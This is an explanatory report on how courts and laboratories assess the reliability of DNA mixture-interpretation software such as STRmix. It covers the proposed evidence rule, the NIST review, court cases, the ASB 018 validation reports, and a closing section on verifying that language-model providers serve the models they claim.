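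In May 2026, the committee declined to recommend the rule for the time being and revised it. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" and requires the party offering the evidence to give notice. That party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Like Rule 702, the draft sets no maximum error rate. It would not have changed the result in *Anderson*, where an expert testified.

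Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned to study the draft further at its next meeting. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee met in Boston on October 15 and opened with a panel on deepfakes, which a separate draft rule covers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that the published proposal did not survive public comment. He adds that no federal rule squarely prevents, for example, a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT had concluded the defendant was guilty.

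## NIST's review: does the testing cover the case at hand?

The courts in *Anderson* relied on error rates from other samples, most of which had fewer contributors than the four-person mixture on the gun. A main concern of *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), the final version of a NIST review, is whether such rates apply to a particular case. The reviewers had set out to assess from public data how reliable mixture interpretation is. After public comments on their 2021 draft, they concluded that no general assessment was feasible for likelihood ratios.

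NIST's review calls a method reliable if it is consistently accurate, and says the degree of reliability depends on the sample. A program can do very well on a mixture with plenty of DNA from two people and much worse on one with traces from four. The review therefore considers it inappropriate to apply an overall reliability figure to a single case. The person assessing the case needs test results from samples of known origin that are about as complex as the one in dispute.

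Butler and colleagues point to one mixture from the study in which TrueAllele and STRmix agreed on the category in about 91% of comparisons. For that mixture, TrueAllele gave a ratio of about one in 100 million and STRmix gave about 10 million. The overall agreement rate would be little reassurance to a defendant whose sample resembled it.

### Factor space

Butler and colleagues use the term "factor space" for the full range of conditions that can affect a result. Each factor is like an axis of this space, and each sample is a point in it. The main factors are the number of contributors, how many alleles they share, the proportion of DNA from each, and the amount and quality of the DNA. Software settings, the hypotheses being compared, and laboratory choices such as the analytical threshold are also factors. The tested range is a region within this space.

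Even a coarse division of the space, with five factors at four levels each, gives 1,024 combinations. The 31-laboratory STRmix study included 2,825 mixtures, which would be fewer than three per combination even if the laboratories had spread them evenly.

A laboratory does not need to test every combination. If a program performs well on samples with more contributors, less DNA or more degradation than the one in the case, that is a good reason to trust it on the case sample. But it isn't always clear which sample is easier. Peak heights are little help in deciding whose alleles are whose when two people contribute equally. They are more informative when one person contributes far less than the other, but some of that person's alleles may be missing.

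The review cites a comparison of eight laboratories by Boodoosingh and colleagues, who found that results became essentially identical once a contributor had left roughly 100 to 150 picograms of DNA (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram). Butler and colleagues note that the comparison does not settle whether laboratories should stop using the software below that level.

### What to measure when there is no true ratio

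A laboratory can check a scale with a reference weight, but there is no reference standard for a likelihood ratio. Its value depends on the hypotheses, the statistical model, the allele frequencies and the assumed number of contributors, and competent experts can choose these differently. Butler and colleagues therefore describe likelihood ratios as assigned, not measured. If a laboratory made the mixture itself, it knows whether a person contributed and so whether the ratio should be above or below 1, but not whether it should be 1,000 or 100,000.

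The laboratory can still measure how often ratios fall on the wrong side of 1, how much they vary between runs and between laboratories, how well they separate contributors from non-contributors, and whether they are calibrated. Calibration is hard to check for large ratios because testing a ratio of a billion directly takes more than a billion comparisons with non-contributors. The alternative is importance sampling, which draws rare cases more often and gives each one less weight.

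### What the public data leave out

Butler and colleagues examined 72 published studies of DNA software and 20 summaries of laboratories' internal validation. They found too little detail for an outsider to assess reliability. Many studies showed their results only as graphs and did not give the individual likelihood ratios. Many also omitted the genotypes, so a reader could not tell how many alleles the contributors shared. The review lists 14 items that a reviewer would want for each test, including the true and assumed numbers of contributors, the amount of DNA and the analytical threshold. Riman and colleagues showed that fuller publication is possible. In their three-laboratory comparison, they published 913 ratios for contributors and 56,857 for non-contributors from each laboratory.

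The checks that laboratories already undergo do not make up for the missing details, although their absence does not show that anyone did a study badly. An external auditor answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions about whether the laboratory did the required types of study, and has no way to judge how well the software performed. Proficiency tests, which check analysts' work on prepared samples, mostly use two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA. When one provider set a four-person mixture with missing alleles, participants assumed three to five contributors and reported ratios from 100 to 10²⁸. Seven results wrongly excluded a contributor.

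Several laboratories invited the NIST team to inspect their validation data privately. The team declined because everyone else would then just have to trust the team instead of the laboratory. A private inspection might still have found mistakes, and NIST has less at stake than a laboratory defending its own method. But a defence expert still could not have picked out the tests most like a client's sample, which is the comparison the review recommends.

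### The limits set in 2016

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group that advised the White House, had tried to define the tested range. Its 2016 report distinguished foundational validity from validity as applied. A method has the first if tests have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, and the second if the analyst used it properly in the case. Judge Gonzalo Curiel (2024), in *United States v. Ortiz*, recounts that PCAST considered foundational validity proven for mixtures of three people's DNA if the person of interest had left at least 20% of it. PCAST expected the range to grow as researchers published more evidence. In a 2017 addendum, it advised judges to check whether published studies covered samples like the one before them.

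The developers of STRmix responded with the 31-laboratory study, published in 2018, which extended the range to five contributors, again with at least 20% from the person of interest. The study addressed the complaint about complexity better than the one about independence, because the laboratories used STRmix and its developers published their combined results. Abebe and colleagues list PCAST among many who wanted groups with no stake in the outcome to do the testing. Eight years after PCAST's report, the NIST review still recommended studies independent of the developers.

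### Ortiz: was it five people or six?

A laboratory can know exactly which kinds of samples its software was tested on and still not know whether a particular sample is one of them. San Diego police found a handgun in a car carrying Francisco Ortiz and three other people. Their laboratory had validated STRmix for DNA mixtures from up to five people and treated larger mixtures as unsuitable. The analyst assumed that the sample from the gun contained DNA from five people, and STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 542 million in favour of Ortiz being one of them. Judge Curiel excluded the result in June 2024 because the prosecution had not reliably shown that the sample was one STRmix had been validated to analyse.

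Mixtures tend to look as if they have fewer contributors than they do, because people share alleles and weak alleles go undetected. In the 31-laboratory study, analysts miscounted 64% of the five-person mixtures and all 65 six-person mixtures, always by counting too few people. A simulation cited in the ruling found that 86% of six-person mixtures would look like mixtures of five or fewer. A limit of five contributors will therefore allow some six-person mixtures through.

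Curiel took these studies as strong evidence that the analyst had undercounted in this case too, but they don't support a conclusion that strong. They measure how often a six-person mixture looks like a five-person one. The court needed to know how often a mixture that looks like it has five contributors actually has six, which also depends on how common six-person mixtures are. Suppose analysts assign five contributors to 36% of five-person mixtures and to half of six-person mixtures. If five-person and six-person mixtures are equally common, 58% of the mixtures assigned five contributors actually have six. If six-person mixtures are a tenth as common as five-person ones, only 12% do.

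The evidence about the sample was stronger. Several loci showed twelve peaks, which would take at least six people unless some peaks were false, and the analyst dismissed two as artefacts. Two of the people in the car were mother and daughter, who must share at least one allele at every locus, but nobody had told the analyst. The sample held only 450 picograms of DNA, below the recommended 500, and repeated testing used some of it. Divided equally among five people, 450 picograms is 90 each, below the level at which Boodoosingh's laboratories agreed.

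The prosecution also argued that a miscount would not matter, because assuming too few people usually makes STRmix more likely to exclude someone. But in the laboratory's tests on five-person mixtures, undercounting had produced some false inclusions. The largest had a ratio of 539, about a million times smaller than Ortiz's, which gave the argument some support. However, the prosecution had no tests on six-person mixtures, and Curiel refused to extrapolate. He noted that the laboratory did not analyse six-person mixtures as if they had five contributors.

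### How other courts have treated the limits

Orrick (2019) had dealt with a similar problem in *United States v. Williams*, a double murder case. The sample came from a car door handle, and the laboratory had validated the program, Bullet, for four contributors. According to Midpage's summary of the case, the laboratory first found at least five contributors, then four when it retested the sample in 2018. According to Curiel, the laboratory had not validated Bullet for five contributors, and the program gave a substantially lower ratio with the number set to five than with it set to four. Orrick excluded the evidence because the prosecution had not reliably established that there were four contributors.

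In *United States v. Johnston* (2025), a federal court in New York excluded DNA results from a comforter used by six biological relatives. *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston* (Hausman, Pollock and colleagues, 2025), a brief by defence lawyers supporting the ruling, attributes the decision to gaps in the laboratory's capability, the complexity of the sample and the government's failure to give the laboratory necessary facts. The judge also found the results irrelevant because nobody disputed that Johnston's DNA was on his own comforter, so the exclusion did not depend only on the tested range. The government's appeal was still before the Second Circuit in December 2025.

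A court may admit a result even when the sample falls outside PCAST's limits. In *United States v. Lewis* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota admitted a STRmix ratio of more than a billion linking Kenneth Lewis to a gun. The mixture had four contributors, one more than PCAST's limit, but the court relied on the 31-laboratory study and another by the FBI. Lewis had left an estimated 56% of the DNA and the smallest contributor 6%. Lewis's lawyers argued that the mixture failed PCAST's 20% minimum because they applied it to the smallest contributor. Under Curiel's description, the minimum applies to the person of interest, and Lewis's share was well above it.

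The same court barred STRmix results that ruled out the police officers and landlord who had scuffled with Lewis, because that evidence fell below the program's established threshold for reliability. It admitted another STRmix result from the same gun. A tested range therefore has to specify the conclusion being drawn as well as the kind of sample.

In *United States v. Gissantaner*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan excluded a ratio of 49 million for a three-person mixture in which the smallest contributor had left 7%. The Sixth Circuit reversed in 2021, treating disputes over a method's accuracy as "grist for adversarial examination, not grounds for exclusion". In *United States v. Jazzmon Russell* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the defendant in a firearm case, but it did not publish the decision, so other courts do not have to follow it.

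### Letting the challenger choose the test

Judges in these cases had no agreed procedure for deciding which test results were relevant. Abebe and colleagues propose one, called robust adversarial testing, in which the defence chooses the test conditions. They adapted it from research on machine-learning systems, which often perform worse when their inputs change slightly. An AI agent's failure rate can similarly change in a new setting.

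Let *A* be the program and *Q* a distribution of inputs, such as two-person mixtures with 100 to 200 picograms of DNA. The defence chooses a family *F* of such distributions and a test, check(*A*, *Q*), that returns Pass or Fail. The test might require an error rate below 1%. The program passes robust adversarial testing only if

check(*A*, *Q*) = Pass for every *Q* in *F*.

For a two-person sample, one distribution might match the amount of DNA, another the manufacturer of the laboratory's equipment, and a third the share of DNA from each contributor. Good results on one distribution cannot compensate for a failure on another.

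Abebe and colleagues illustrate why testing needs to cover the case at hand with an imaginary program that is right on 99% of mixtures and always wrong on the other 1%. In a study of 10,000 mixtures, it makes 100 errors and looks excellent. But if the defendant's sample belongs to the 1%, the program will be wrong every time it is run.

Suppose, to extend their example, that the program fails whenever a mixture has both five contributors and very little DNA. If 1,000 of the 10,000 mixtures have five contributors, 1,000 have very little DNA and 100 have both, its accuracy is 90% on the five-person mixtures, 90% on the low-DNA mixtures and zero on the 100 with both features. A pass mark of 85% would miss the fault unless the family included that combination. Abebe and colleagues therefore suggest matching the defendant's sample on several features at once.

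Each extra feature leaves fewer test samples. PROVEDIt, the largest and most widely used public collection, has 5,160 mixtures. If one mixture in five matches the defendant's sample on any given feature, and the features are unrelated, the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence rises quickly:

| Features matched | Mixtures left | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,160 | 0.06% |
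| 1 | 1,032 | 0.29% |
| 2 | 206 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 41 | 7.0% |
| 4 | 8 | 31% |

Even these limits are too low, because the collection was made from only 37 combinations of genotypes and its mixtures are not independent trials. Under the proposal, a program fails the check if there are too few samples to estimate its performance confidently. That puts the burden of missing data on the side that wants to use the program, which is reasonable in a criminal trial. But a challenger could make any program fail by adding features until almost no samples were left.

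### Keeping out an unfair family

Abebe and colleagues recognise this danger. They rule out trivial choices, such as a distribution of a single known failure, and warn that too many distributions, or overly specific ones, would prevent any statistical software from being used. Their main safeguard is the law of evidence, which lets the prosecution ask a judge to exclude irrelevant test results. The features should come from the defendant's case, such as the number of contributors or the amount of DNA.

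Ancestry could be a relevant feature too. Flores, Ly and colleagues (2023), in *Decreased Accuracy of Forensic DNA Mixture Analysis for Groups with Lower Genetic Diversity*, studied 244 human groups and found more false inclusions in groups with lower genetic diversity. A defendant from such a group would have good reason to ask for tests on members of that group.

Even if every feature must be relevant, a challenger could try hundreds of combinations and present the one where the program did worst. With 20 features, there are 190 pairs. A program with a 99% chance of passing each check would have only a 15% chance of passing all 190 if the checks were independent. The pairs overlap, so the real figure would differ, but a good program could still fail by bad luck. A judge could require the defence to name its features and pass mark before seeing any results, and could adjust the pass mark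 for the number of checks. The prosecution could then object to a feature as irrelevant without knowing whether it helped or hurt its case.

Abebe and colleagues don't say what should happen when the two sides disagree about the family or the pass mark. That disagreement would hardly have mattered in *Ortiz*. The sample had twelve peaks at several loci, so a family that included six-person mixtures was plainly relevant. STRmix would have failed the check at any pass mark because nobody had validated it on such mixtures.

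## Five DNA validation reports that met their standard

Judge Curiel could exclude the DNA result in *Ortiz* partly because the San Diego laboratory had limited its use of STRmix to samples with at most five contributors. A laboratory should find such limits in its validation study, and an American standard, ASB 018, lists what the study must cover. Complying with it can help get a result admitted, as it did in *Anderson*. But in April 2026 five researchers reported that a laboratory can comply with ASB 018 without setting any limit on the samples it analyses.

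### What ASB 018 requires

ASB 018 is the AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020). The American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) set up the board in 2015 to write forensic standards. In the board's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

The standard divides validation into two parts. Developmental validation tests whether the program's formulas and settings work as intended, and the developer may do it. Internal validation is the laboratory's own testing, which the developer's tests cannot replace. Both must address four properties:

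- accuracy, or whether the program gives the expected likelihood ratio where someone can check it by hand or with other software;
- sensitivity, or whether it supports the presence of people who contributed;
- specificity, or whether it supports the absence of people who did not;
- precision, or how much the ratio varies between runs.

The laboratory must use samples of known origin that represent its intended casework, including some with little or damaged DNA. It must evaluate the inputs that change from run to run and consider what happens if an analyst assumes too many or too few contributors. After a software change that could affect results, it must test again or write down why it did not. It must record the settings of every analysis so that an outsider can repeat the analysis. The laboratory's own DNA technical leader approves the evidence of compliance.

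SWGDAM, which advises the FBI, did not intend its June 2015 guidelines to apply retroactively (*SWGDAM Guidelines on "Probabilistic Genotyping Systems" (Part 1)*, 2015). ASB 018 advises laboratories to review their earlier studies but does not require it. During drafting, a commenter asked the AAFS Standards Board for a binding rule because so many laboratories had already validated their software, but the board refused.

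A laboratory can also adopt only part of the standard. *OSAC Registry Standard Details*, a Texas register, records that the state's Department of Public Safety adopted ASB 018 in October 2023 but left out the provisions on documentation and proof of compliance until May 2025.

### The most lenient reading

In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) examined the five validation reports on DNA software that they found in a public repository for American crime laboratories. All five cover STRmix. Two are from New York City, for versions 2.4 and 2.7, and the others are from Colorado, Maryland, and Palm Beach County in Florida. They date from 2016 to 2024 and run to more than 280 pages. Only the Maryland report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the five are older than the standard.

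The researchers listed every "shall" that applied to internal validation and, where the wording was ambiguous, generally chose the reading that was easiest to satisfy:

| Requirement in ASB 018 | What Jin and colleagues accepted |
|---|---|
| Perform "sufficient studies" of variability | At least two samples covering one source of variability |
| Evaluate inputs that vary from run to run | Any experiment that changed an input |
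| "Consider" a wrong number of contributors | Any discussion of its effect on the system's behaviour |
| Evaluate which sample types, and how many of each, suit the intended use | Any claim that the samples were suitable |

On this reading, all five reports complied with the standard. But all five fell short when the researchers compared them with the standard's aims, which they had to infer from its text and an accompanying factsheet. The researchers understood the main aim to be establishing which kinds of DNA samples a laboratory can use the program on.

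### Tests that left out the analyst

In their main tests of sensitivity and specificity, the New York and Colorado laboratories used analysts' estimates of the number of contributors. Palm Beach and Maryland used the true number, which no analyst has in a real case.

In New York's report on STRmix version 2.7, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples (63%), close to the 64% in the 31-laboratory study. With several of these underestimates, STRmix's results favoured excluding people who had contributed. A test that supplies the true number of contributors cannot detect such errors.

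The New York laboratory wrote that a "trained analyst" would notice that some wrong results looked odd and would correct them. That may be true, but the laboratory did not test it. It could have given analysts a mix of correct and wrong results and counted how many of the wrong ones they caught.

In some cases, the laboratory's analysts may not have done the testing. According to a memo in the Colorado report, ESR, which helped develop STRmix, submitted the validation summary and data files. ESR's copyright notice also appears on New York's first report, but the notice alone is weak evidence compared with the memo, because laboratories use a report template from STRmix's developers.

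### Results with no pass mark

ASB 018 defines validation as showing that a process meets its "predetermined specifications", but it doesn't require the laboratory to write any. Maryland found false-positive rates of up to 1.3% and false-negative rates (the share of contributors the program wrongly favours excluding) of up to 16%. It concluded that STRmix had performed "as expected". If the laboratory had set a maximum false-negative rate of 10% beforehand, STRmix would have failed. Without such a limit, a reader cannot tell what result would have counted against the program.

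New York's first report has the same problem with precision. The laboratory wrote that repeated runs stayed within a factor of ten "except for the four-person mixture". Four-person mixtures are among the hardest samples a laboratory handles, so the laboratory should have decided whether to analyse them.

The laboratories can reasonably defend some of their language. The New York laboratory wrote that its false positives were "not a failure of STRmix", and even a correct calculation can favour the wrong hypothesis. But the laboratory still needs to find out which samples produce such results and decide whether to report them.

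None of the five laboratories used the errors it observed to rule out a type of sample. In its second report, New York treats ratios between 0.001 and 1,000 as uninformative. This guards against small false ratios but not large ones, which Jin and colleagues consider common when a sample is poor and a non-contributor shares many alleles with a contributor. Colorado only advised analysts to "exhibit caution" in situations like those that had produced false negatives.

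### Too few samples and too little detail

The number of samples varied widely, and none of the laboratories explained why its number was enough. Maryland tested precision on one four-person sample. New York used eight samples, each from two to five people, for version 2.7. Palm Beach did not repeat the precision test for version 2.6.2 and relied partly on its earlier validation of version 2.4, although a new version can change results.

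To assess sensitivity and specificity, Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures and New York tested 40. If each mixture counts as one independent trial, even a perfect record would be compatible with a failure rate of 16% for Maryland and 7% for New York.

They also tended to test the properties on easy samples. All five checked accuracy only on DNA from one person, although ASB 018 also allows simple two-person mixtures. New York's first validation studied degraded DNA by damaging one single-person sample and examining the ratio only for the person it came from, so it could not show whether degradation makes the program more likely to implicate someone else. Colorado and Maryland made mixtures from relatives, but the other reports mention only "varying" amounts of allele sharing, which is true of almost any set of mixtures.

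An outsider would struggle to check the reports' conclusions. The reports often give the range of one feature, such as the total amount of DNA, but not of another, such as each person's share. New York's first report states in one place that non-contributors received very low ratios or zero, but its graphs show several false positives. It does not list the exact ratios. The NIST review found similar omissions in published studies.

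### How the wording allowed this

A laboratory can "address" precision by rerunning one sample, and can "consider" a wrong number of contributors without measuring how many more errors it causes. ASB 018 also puts the four properties and the analyst's inputs in separate requirements. A laboratory can therefore satisfy both requirements without measuring the error rate with realistic inputs. It can measure the error rate with perfect inputs, and change the inputs in another experiment to see whether the ratio rises or falls.

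The standard repeatedly mentions the program's "limitations" but does not define the word or require laboratories to list them. It requires test samples to represent intended casework but does not require the laboratory to write down what casework it intends to do.

An anonymous comment on a draft warned the AAFS Standards Board that laboratories could meet the standard with studies that were "wholly inadequate". The board replied that the comment gave no specifics and that it could not act on it. Other comments were specific, and one asked for a minimum number of samples or a rule by which a laboratory could decide whether it had enough. The board answered that no single minimum was possible, because a laboratory that does not intend to interpret four-person mixtures needs far fewer of them than one that does. That is a good reason not to set one number for every laboratory, but it does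 not address the request for a rule.

Another commenter asked how much variation between runs was acceptable and wanted the board to restore earlier wording on the subject. The board marked the request as accepted. The final text says precision studies should show the range of values to expect, but gives no acceptable range and does not tell laboratories to choose one.

SWGDAM has drafted a more concrete replacement for its 2015 guidelines. *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module* describes an example laboratory that prepares more than 600 samples, compares each with 10,000 simulated non-contributors, and repeats the analysis assuming one contributor too many and one too few. To test precision, the laboratory analyses five mixtures five times each. But these numbers are only illustrations, and the draft sets no pass marks. When a non-contributor gets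 a ratio above 1, the laboratory reviews the data to determine whether the result is "as expected", a phrase Maryland also used.

In *Comment on Proposed SWGDAM 2025 Guidelines for Internal PGS Validation*, Perlin (2025) objects that the draft guidelines are built around STRmix and neglect other ways to validate software. He has a commercial interest, but the draft itself states that some studies are necessary for one program but not another.

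### What five reports can support

STRmix's developers say 91 American laboratories use it, so Jin and colleagues expect about 100 validation reports to exist. They found five, all on one product, and warn against assuming the rest are similar. Laboratories that volunteer their reports may be more careful than others.

Two of the researchers, Krane and Adams, often testify as experts in cases involving this kind of software, and Adams was a defence expert in several of the cases above. The paper discloses their casework. Readers can check its counts against the public reports, but its account of the standard's aims relies more on the researchers' judgement. For example, they infer that laboratories should test against their customers' expectations, although the standard says only that validation gives customers confidence in the evidence.

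The study also covers validation reports, not the protocols that analysts follow in casework. ASB 018 requires laboratories to base those protocols on their validation, and the board told one commenter that rules for samples outside the tested range belong in the protocols. Some of the five laboratories may therefore have limits in their protocols that the researchers did not see. The study does not measure how well STRmix works, but it gives good evidence that compliance with ASB 018 guarantees very little, because a weak validation study can pass if even one plausible reading of the standard is lenient.

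### A requirement that a laboratory could fail

Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do each task, set a minimum for each task, and require the steps that later steps depend on. They also want people who don't use the standards, such as defence lawyers, to help write them. They would let each laboratory set its own pass mark, as long as it states the mark in a form that results could contradict. A laboratory could still choose a lenient mark, but a court would be able to see what it was.

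The requirement to "address" precision could be rewritten as follows:

> An analyst who does not know who contributed shall assign each test mixture a number of contributors. The laboratory shall group the mixtures by that number and by whether they contain more or less than 500 picograms of DNA, with at least 30 mixtures in every group it intends to analyse. It shall run each mixture ten times, changing only the seed. For each contributor, the highest likelihood ratio shall be at most ten times the lowest. A mixture also fails if a contributor's likelihood ratio is zero in some runs but not others. If any mixture fails, the laboratory shall not use the program on that group in casework until it has changed the settings and passed with 30 new mixtures. The laboratory shall report every attempt.

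If 30 independent mixtures all pass, the zero-failure bound is 9.5%, so the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten such mixtures would fail. More runs per mixture make the test harder to pass. In Susik and colleagues' example, a program's log₁₀ ratio has a standard deviation of 0.5. If that variation is normally distributed, five runs for one contributor to one mixture would stay within a factor of ten of one another 38% of the time, and ten runs only 8% of the time. A program that varied this much on all 30 mixtures would almost certainly fail.

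A laboratory that analyses mixtures of two, three and four people would have six groups, requiring 180 mixtures and 1,800 runs. SWGDAM's example laboratory makes only 25 runs in its final precision test, but it already prepares more than enough samples, so the extra runs would mostly take computer time. The rule is also strict, because a group in which 5% of mixtures would fail has a 79% chance of being rejected. The laboratory could instead test 46 mixtures per group and allow one failure, which would still support a limit of 10% if it chose this rule before the first run.

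## Checking that a language model was run as claimed

A crime laboratory runs STRmix on its own computers, so it can look up which version it used. A customer who uses a language model over the internet relies on a provider, either the model's developer or another company that hosts it, and can't see which model wrote the text or with what settings. Test results for one model are little evidence of customers' safety if the provider serves them another. An auditor can run the same prompt on a trusted copy of the model, but a different answer doesn't prove the provider's claim false, because answers often differ even when the provider is honest and has turned off random sampling.

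### Why answers differ at temperature 0

The cause is rounding, which can make a total depend on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines added eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

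The same request to a language model can give different results because the order in which the server adds numbers changes with its load. The server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the sums differently for small and large batches. A customer can't know how many other people are using the service at that moment. A common explanation for the variation, that graphics processors do many sums in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order, is wrong for language models. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical to the last digit.

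The test that produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs used a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0, with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The most common answer appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". A rounding difference matters only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a smaller model. Answers produced under load often matched the reference answers for hundreds of tokens, but usually diverged immediately after the first mismatch.

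### Making the answers repeatable

Thinking Machines removed the variation by rewriting the operations that add up many numbers, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the size of the batch. With this batch-invariant computation, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But it is slower. A server running a smaller model took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, instead of the usual 26. SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, adopted the method within weeks, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

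Gond and colleagues object that this makes every customer pay for repeatability, even if only one needs it. In their test, a server handling 11 requests at once produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, SGLang had to process the whole batch in the slower way, and output fell to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text at full speed and then checks it:

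1. The server generates a few dozen tokens with ordinary batching.
2. It recomputes those tokens in a single pass of fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same.
3. If a token doesn't match, the server replaces it with the recomputed one, discards everything after it, and continues from there.

Customers see only tokens that have passed the check. When one of the 11 requests had to be repeatable, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. Even when every request had to be repeatable, it was faster than SGLang's repeatable mode on all but one of the workloads tested. Gond and colleagues tried it on only one model, with 8 billion parameters, so how much it would slow down much larger models is uncertain.

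If a provider used either method, an auditor could rerun a request and check for an exact match. But the auditor would need the same type of processor and the same software, and large providers often use several of each.

### What goes wrong at providers

Providers can serve a degraded model without meaning to. Anthropic had three overlapping faults in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a different maximum prompt length. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, and about 30% of users of its coding tool, Claude Code, encountered it at least once. The other two were a configuration error that corrupted the output of several models for days and a compiler fault that disrupted the step that picks out the most likely tokens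 (InfoQ, 2025).

Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, and that the faults were hard to trace because each caused different symptoms on different hardware. The faults would also have been hard for an outsider to catch. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, an auditor who sends 100 requests has a 45% chance of never encountering it.

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its model Kimi K2, so anyone can host it, and some providers may run it incorrectly. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each provider and records whether the model calls an external tool, such as a search engine, for each one. It then compares the results with those from the developer's own service. If both services call a tool on 1,000 requests, and 800 of those requests are the same for both, the provider scores 80%.

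In November 2025, two providers of one K2 version scored 50.6% and 69.5%. These scores look less alarming beside the 84% that Moonshot's own service averaged when the company compared it with itself. Even that average fell short of 100% because the test uses random sampling. Moonshot accepts anything above 80% for that version. For a newer version, tested at a higher temperature, the average was 76% and the pass mark 73%. The similarity scores of 61–72% that Karvonen and colleagues quote from an earlier round should also be compared with the score an honest rerun would get, not with 100%.

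A low score can come from the software running the model rather than the model itself. An engineer who ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, another serving program, got 218 valid tool calls where Moonshot's service had made 1,286. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces most of the failures to a missing marker at the end of the prompt. Without it, the model continued the prompt's text instead of starting a reply. The software also garbled some empty messages and rejected valid tool calls whose labels had an unexpected format. Fixing the prompts raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000 without any change to the weights. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools not listed in the request. Moonshot's service blocks these with a separate component, which is not part of the published weights.

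Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many reports of odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings. The company says its own service now enforces the right settings in thinking mode. It also found widespread differences between other providers' services and its own, and now offers a set of six tests that takes about 15 hours on two large servers. Such tests are good at finding broken installations, but less useful against a provider that deliberately saves money by serving a slightly worse model, which may still pass.

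### Replaying the random draws

Token-DiFR, the method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, looks for such differences token by token while allowing for rounding. It works because anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the Gumbel noise that the serving software added to the scores. The check has five steps:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on the model, the settings and the seed.
2. The provider generates an answer, using noise from that seed.
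3. The auditor feeds the prompt and the provider's whole answer into a trusted copy of the model, which calculates the scores at every position. Each calculation starts from the provider's text up to that point, so an early mismatch does not spoil the rest of the comparison.
4. At each position, the auditor adds the same noise and sees which token the trusted copy would have chosen. The margin is that token's total minus the total of the token the provider returned.
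5. The auditor averages the margins over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold.

In symbols, if *v* is the auditor's token, *c* is the provider's, *s* is a score, *g* is the noise and *T* is the temperature, then

margin = (*s_v* + *T* *g_v*) − (*s_c* + *T* *g_c*).

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the vocabulary has only three tokens:

| Token | Score in the trusted copy | Noise from the seed | Total |
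|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| dog | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| fish | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The trusted copy picks "dog". If the provider also returned "dog", the margin is zero. If it returned "cat", the margin is 0.1, which rounding could explain. For example, the provider's processor might have calculated scores of 2.06 for "cat" and 1.45 for "dog", giving totals of 2.36 and 2.35. If the provider returned "fish", the margin is 1.3, and rounding is a much less likely explanation.

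One large margin proves little, because honest runs occasionally produce them too. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, about one token in a thousand had a margin above 0.15, but more than one in 10,000 exceeded 1.3. The auditor therefore caps the largest margins, so that a few extreme values can't dominate, and averages over hundreds or thousands of tokens. To see how large this average gets in honest runs, the auditor first runs the correct model on trusted machines, including any other hardware it considers acceptable. It can then choose a threshold that honest batches exceed only 1% of the time.

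### How well the replay works

Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They report that honest providers and the auditor chose the same token more than 98% of the time. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B, the figure dropped to 97% on a different type of processor and 95% with different serving software.

The rate of agreement alone would be a poor test, because a degraded model also produces the same token as the auditor's most of the time. Quantization, for example, degrades a model by storing its weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Copies with 4-bit weights, instead of the usual 16-bit, still produced the auditor's token 92–93% of the time, but their margins were larger when the tokens differed. On Llama 3.1 8B, one token in a hundred from the 4-bit copy had a margin above 1.04.

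Token-DiFR used batches of 300 tokens to distinguish 4-bit copies of Qwen3-30B from copies run as claimed. If an auditor picked one batch of each kind at random, the 4-bit batch would have the higher average margin more than 99.9% of the time. An auditor who can tolerate only 1% false alarms would do better with more text. Under that limit, the detection score rose from 0.977 with 300 tokens to 1.000 with 1,000, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

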